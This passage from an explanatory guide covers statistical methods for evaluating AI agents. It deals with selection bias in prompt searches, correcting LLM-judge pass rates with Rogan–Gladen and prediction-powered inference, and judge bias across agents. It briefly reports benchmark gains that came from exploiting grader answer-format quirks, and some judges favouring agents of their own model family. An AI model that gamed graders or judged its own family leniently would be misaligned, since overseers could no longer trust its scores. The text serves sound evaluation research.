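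If the variants do differ, choosing the highest score helps, but by less than it appears to. Assume that their true success rates on the 100 refund tasks have a standard deviation of 1 point. The developer can afford 50 runs per task in total:

| Variants | Runs per task for each variant | Winner's apparent lead over the average variant | Winner's true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 7.5 points | 0.7 points |
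| 10 | 5 | 2.7 points | 0.9 points |

Testing fewer variants more often produces a smaller apparent improvement but a larger real one.

Automated searches repeat this selection many times. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied methods in which a language model proposes changes to an agent's prompts, stored instructions or scaffold, and software keeps the changes that raise the agent's score. They examined eight searches with each of two methods on Terminal-Bench. The searches ended with recorded gains of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but when the researchers retested the same versions with eight runs per task, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points.

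Zeng and colleagues generated 100 sets of instructions and estimated that choosing the best one for each task would gain about 3.3 points more than luck alone could explain. But in a second pool of 100, neither single runs nor LLM judges beat chance at identifying the better of two sets. A single run per task was right 49.7% of the time, and LLM judges that read the traces were right 45% to 49% of the time.

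A developer can get an unbiased estimate of the winner's performance by running it again and ignoring the scores that led to its selection. To predict how it will perform for new customers, the developer should do these new runs on tasks that were not used in the search.

Rerunning the agent won't reveal a flaw in the grader, however. Zeng and colleagues examined large improvements reported on twelve benchmarks and found that adding one sentence to the original prompt typically reproduced 90% of the gain. The sentence often specified the only answer format the grader accepted. When they fixed the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 to 0.8 points.

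Comparing two search methods requires repeating the entire search, because each search can produce a different final version. If those versions' true success rates have variance τ², then σ² + τ² replaces σ² in the formula for the number of repeats. In 171 published comparisons, the median lead over the strongest competitor was 3.4 points. Detecting a lead of that size would take about 5 searches per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Only 6 of the 171 results were averages over more than one search. With one search each, the best of four methods on Terminal-Bench would come first 33% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

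## Correcting pass rates for a judge's systematic errors

Suppose a judge scores 1,000 refund runs and passes 55% of them. It passes 90% of the runs in which the agent handled the refund correctly (the judge's sensitivity) and fails 80% of the runs in which the agent didn't (the judge's specificity). Scoring more runs or calling the judge again would make the 55% more precise but no closer to the agent's true success rate, because the judge would still pass one in five of the runs the agent got wrong.

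### From the true rate to the observed rate

Let θ be the agent's true success rate. The judge's passes come from successful runs that it rightly passes and failed runs that it wrongly passes, so the observed pass rate is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

If the agent succeeds half the time, p = 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.55. Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

p = Jθ + (1 − specificity), where J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

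Youden's J is the share of successful runs that the judge passes minus the share of failed runs that it passes. Here, J is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70.

The judge's errors shrink every difference between agents' success rates to 0.7 times its true size. If one agent truly succeeds 50% of the time and another 55%, the judge passes 55% and 58.5% of their runs, so a 5-point gap appears as 3.5 points. Detecting the smaller gap takes about twice as many runs, since 1/0.7² ≈ 2.

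The errors raise some scores and lower others. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time gets a pass rate of 34%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 83%. The two kinds of error cancel only at a true rate of 67%.

### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

Solving the equation for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the refund agent, the corrected pass rate is (0.55 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.70 = 0.50. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for LLM judges.

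A developer rarely knows the two error rates, so people have to label some runs that the judge also scores. These runs form a calibration set. If people label 100 successful and 100 failed runs, and the judge passes 90 of the successes and 20 of the failures, the estimates are 0.90 and 0.80. Both could easily be off by several points, which makes the corrected rate less certain. With n judged runs, m₁ labelled successes and m₀ labelled failures, its variance is approximately

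[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀] / J²

With 1,000 judged runs, the 95% interval for the corrected pass rate is about ±15 points with 50 labelled runs, ±8 with 200 and ±5 with 1,000, if half the labelled runs are successes. The uncorrected interval is only ±3 points, from 52% to 58%, but it misses the true rate. In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 judged runs and 200 labelled ones, the uncorrected interval almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected one did about 95% of the time.

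The developer must choose which runs to label without looking at the judge's verdicts. If people label only the runs that the judge marked as failed, the calibration set includes none of the failures the judge missed, so the judge's specificity appears to be 100%.

The correction becomes unreliable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by J. If J is 0.2, a 1-point error in the pass rate becomes a 5-point error in the corrected rate. Im's judge is an extreme case. It passed about 98.5% of the runs that τ²-bench scored as successes and 92% of those it scored as failures, so its J was about 0.06. A 1-point change in its pass rate would move the corrected rate by 16 points.

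Even with a fairly good judge, the corrected pass rate may be less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. If the 200 labelled runs are a random sample of the agent's runs, the developer could ignore the judge and report the share that people passed, with an interval of ±6.9 points. The Rogan–Gladen interval is wider, at ±8.3 points, and would still be ±7.0 with unlimited judged runs. Lee and colleagues show that when sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85% before the correction can improve on the labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences.

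### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses the same labels more efficiently. It takes the judge's pass rate on the unlabelled runs and subtracts the difference between the judge's and people's pass rates on the labelled runs. For example, if people pass 100 of 200 randomly chosen runs and the judge passes 110, the judge's rate is 5 percentage points too high. If the judge also passes 55% of the unlabelled runs, the estimate is 50%.

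A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much the judge counts:

θ = people's pass rate on the labelled runs + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other runs − judge's pass rate on the labelled runs)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The software chooses the λ that minimises the variance. If the judge is nearly useless, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes unstable.

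For the refund agent, with 200 labelled runs and 1,000 others, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Estimate and 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 55% ± 3.1 (biased) |
| People alone | 50% ± 6.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 50% ± 8.3 |
| PPI | 50% ± 6.2 |
| PPI++ | 50% ± 5.3 |

People would have to label about 340 runs to match PPI++ without a judge, so the judge's 1,000 verdicts replace about 140 labels.

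*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples whenever the judge is imperfect. The paper also compares the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++ and 35 to 44 for PPI. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were almost useless, at 76 to 96 points wide.

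These judges were weak, though, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The standard formula would give intervals of about 24 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 labels alone. The study therefore shows that PPI++ handles a weak judge much better than Rogan–Gladen does, but it doesn't show that such a judge is worth using.

Evidence on agent traces is more limited. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) includes a case study that uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge on R-Judge, a set of agent conversations labelled for safety.

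### Reusing labels from another agent

PPI needs labelled runs from the agent under test. Suppose the 200 labelled runs come from an older agent that succeeded only 25% of the time, and the judge passed 37.5% of them, which is 12.5 percentage points too many. Subtracting 12.5 points from the new agent's judged pass rate of 55% gives 42.5%, although its true success rate is 50%.

The Rogan–Gladen estimator would still give 50%, because it uses the judge's separate error rates on successes and failures, which don't depend on how often the agent succeeds. Lee and colleagues present this as its main advantage. A developer could label one set of runs and use it for every later version of the agent.

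But this works only if the judge has the same error rates on every agent. Suppose a new agent also succeeds half the time but writes longer replies, and the judge passes only 85% of its successes instead of 90%. The judge then passes 52.5% of the agent's runs, and correcting with the old error rates gives (0.525 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 46.4%. Two equally good agents now seem to be 3.6 points apart, and more runs would make the developer more confident in this false gap. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that length and style could cause this problem, and suggest estimating separate error rates for short and long responses.

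Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested shared labels on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge read their reasoning with the final answer removed. The answer key supplied the true labels. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 points better than Qwen. The estimated leads, with 95% intervals, were:

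| Method | Labels | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | None | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen | Qwen's answers only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen | Both models, twice as many | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ | Both models, same total | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

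Using Qwen's labels to correct both models' pass rates made the error in the gap between them worse. The judge, Mistral Large, passed 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, so its scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen. When the same error rates are used for both models, the correction divides the observed gap by J. J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers, so the corrected gap grew to about 33 points. The correction magnified the effect of the judge's unequal errors as if it were a real difference in quality.

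PPI++ correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead. With Mistral Large as the judge, the interval excludes the true lead of 4.8 points, and with Gemma 4 31B it only just includes it. Fiedler attributes this to the weak judges. Chance may also have contributed, because the study randomly split the questions into labelled and unlabelled sets only once, and with a weak judge the result depends mostly on the labelled set.

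Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and checking whether the values differ before sharing labels. This requires labels from every model, so sharing avoids less of the labeling work. The check can also miss a problem. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the difference in Mistral Large's J was not statistically significant, yet shared labels put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero.

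### Unequal errors on agent runs

The same problem occurs with agents. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the study of web-browsing agents, compared judges' error rates on tasks that both agents in a pair had failed, and ruled out equal rates in 26.7% of comparisons. Across 90 combinations of a judge and two agents, the judge's estimate of the gap between the agents was off by 4.3 points on average and by 13.1 at worst.

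Part of that error is the shrinkage that any imperfect judge causes. The part due to unequal error rates was statistically significant in only 10 of the 90 combinations, but for five judges it widened Claude's lead over Llama by 7.5 to 12.2 points. Correcting an agent's scores with error rates taken from other agents did not work, because those rates differed from its own.

A judge could also be lenient toward agents from its own model family, but the evidence is mixed. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested this on phone agents by comparing each judge's leniency with that of judges from other families. Averaged over six judging methods, a Qwen judge wrongly passed 8.8 percentage points fewer of the Qwen agent's failures than expected. A GPT-5-mini judge showed no clear difference overall, but with the simplest method it wrongly passed 11 points more of its own family's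 failures than expected. The 11-point estimate is based on 56 failed runs and has an interval of 1 to 21 points.

### How judge errors change rankings

If a judge had the same error rates on every agent and J were positive, an agent with a higher true pass rate would also have a higher expected pass rate from the judge, so only chance could change the agents' order. Large changes in rank therefore suggest that the judge's error rates differ between agents.

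The same study's dataset, MobileJudgeBench, contains 931 runs by four agents on tasks from six phone benchmarks. People judged 52.8% of the runs successful. Accuracy across the 30 combinations of judging method and model ranged from 76.4% to 90.9%. Some judges were far too strict and others far too lenient:

| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3 (final state) with GPT-5-mini | 62% | 93% | 36% |
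| Simple baseline with Gemini 3 Flash | 96% | 85% | 58% |
| SPA-Bench method with Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 98% | 60% | 71% |

The strict and lenient judges have similar accuracy (76% and 80%), but for the same runs, the success rate measured by the lenient judge would be twice that measured by the strict one.

The study also ranked the 24 combinations of agent and benchmark by success rate, and judge errors moved some by up to 13 places. The correlation with the human ranking was 0.97 for the best judges and 0.69 for the worst, where 1 means an identical order. Some of this movement is due to chance, since each combination has only 19 to 67 runs and several have nearly equal success rates.

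The kinds of mistakes the judges made suggest why they would affect agents differently. GPT-5-mini judges often relied too much on the last screenshot. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then navigated away, and the judges failed it because the final screen showed a different location. These judges would wrongly fail an agent that habitually returns to the home screen more often than one that stops as soon as it finishes. Qwen judges more often overlooked a condition in the task. For example, they accepted any parking lot when the user had asked for the nearest one. They would therefore inflate the pass rate of an agent that ignores details.

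A judge's precision, the share of its passes that are correct, did not correlate with how well it ranked the agents. A strict judge can have high precision while missing many successes, and it may miss more for some agents than for others. Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, had a correlation of 0.87 with ranking quality, so it is a better guide for choosing a judge.

Correcting each agent's score does not always improve the ranking. Lee and colleagues ranked six models on Chatbot Arena 100 times, with a different random set of labels each time. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the uncorrected scores never gave the right order, and the corrected scores gave it 37% of the time. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the uncorrected scores already gave the right order 86% of the time, and the correction reduced this to 46% by adding noise. With labels for 40% of the data instead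 of 10%, the correction helped GPT-4.1 too, raising its share of correct rankings from 61% to 75%.

### Using limits on the judge's errors

A small calibration set can give implausible error rates by chance. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by limiting the judge's sensitivity and specificity to plausible ranges based on the labelled data. If the judge correctly fails 9 of 10 labelled failures, for example, the method allows a specificity between about 71% and 94%. Within these ranges, it finds the combination of success rate, sensitivity and specificity that best explains both the labelled and unlabelled data.

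The limits reduce variance but can introduce a small bias. On tests with toxic comments and unsafe model answers, the method had up to about 9% lower mean squared error than the alternatives. A version that estimates separate error rates for cases where the judge is more or less confident reduced it by up to about 30%. These gains correspond to reductions of at most about 5% and 16% in root mean squared error. Shen and colleagues assume that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same model, so their method doesn't make it safe to reuse labels from another agent.

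When no labelled runs cover a new agent, a developer can still report a range of possible pass rates. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends correcting a score only when the labelled runs cover the agent and the judge is informative, and otherwise reporting the set of rates that fit the evidence. Suppose results from earlier agents suggest that the judge's sensitivity is between 85% and 95% and its specificity is between 75% and 85%. An observed pass rate of 55% is then consistent with any true rate from 43% to 57%. The paper also recommends that people check a random sample of runs, and that developers report each agent's possible ranks, such as "first or second", instead of a single ranking.

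### When the people disagree

All of these corrections treat people's labels as the truth. If the refund agent succeeds in 50% of runs but reviewers also pass a tenth of its failed runs, the corrected rate will approach 55% rather than 50% as they label more runs. Reviewers are especially likely to pass failed runs when traces are long, because they can overlook the same unauthorised refund as the judge.

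In MobileJudgeBench, two to four people labelled each run, and any two of them agreed 88.4% of the time. If their errors were independent and equally common on successes and failures, each person would be right about 94% of the time. They discussed their disagreements and settled on one label, which probably corrected many oversights. But the top three automated judges were between 90.6% and 90.9% accurate, so a few wrong labels among the 931 could change their order.

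Discussion works well when one reviewer has missed something. If a reviewer fails a refund run because they think the agent never read the policy, a colleague can point to the span where it did. But discussion can't supply evidence that is missing from the trace, such as a payment tool's response.

Other disagreements are about the standard, as when two reviewers read the same "I suppose so" and disagree about whether the customer consented. They can agree on a rule, but the rule determines what the score measures, and the shop may want a different one. The final labels also don't show how many runs depended on the rule. In Wang and colleagues' study of desktop agents, reviewers labelled runs before seeing the annotators' labels, so the original disagreement could still be measured.

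A developer can show the effect of unresolved cases by calculating the score twice. Suppose reviewers agree that 90 of 200 refund runs succeeded and 90 failed, but can't agree on the other 20. The success rate is 45% if the disputed runs count as failures and 55% if they count as successes. Labelling more runs under the same unclear rule would not narrow that range, but it could narrow if the shop defined what counts as consent.
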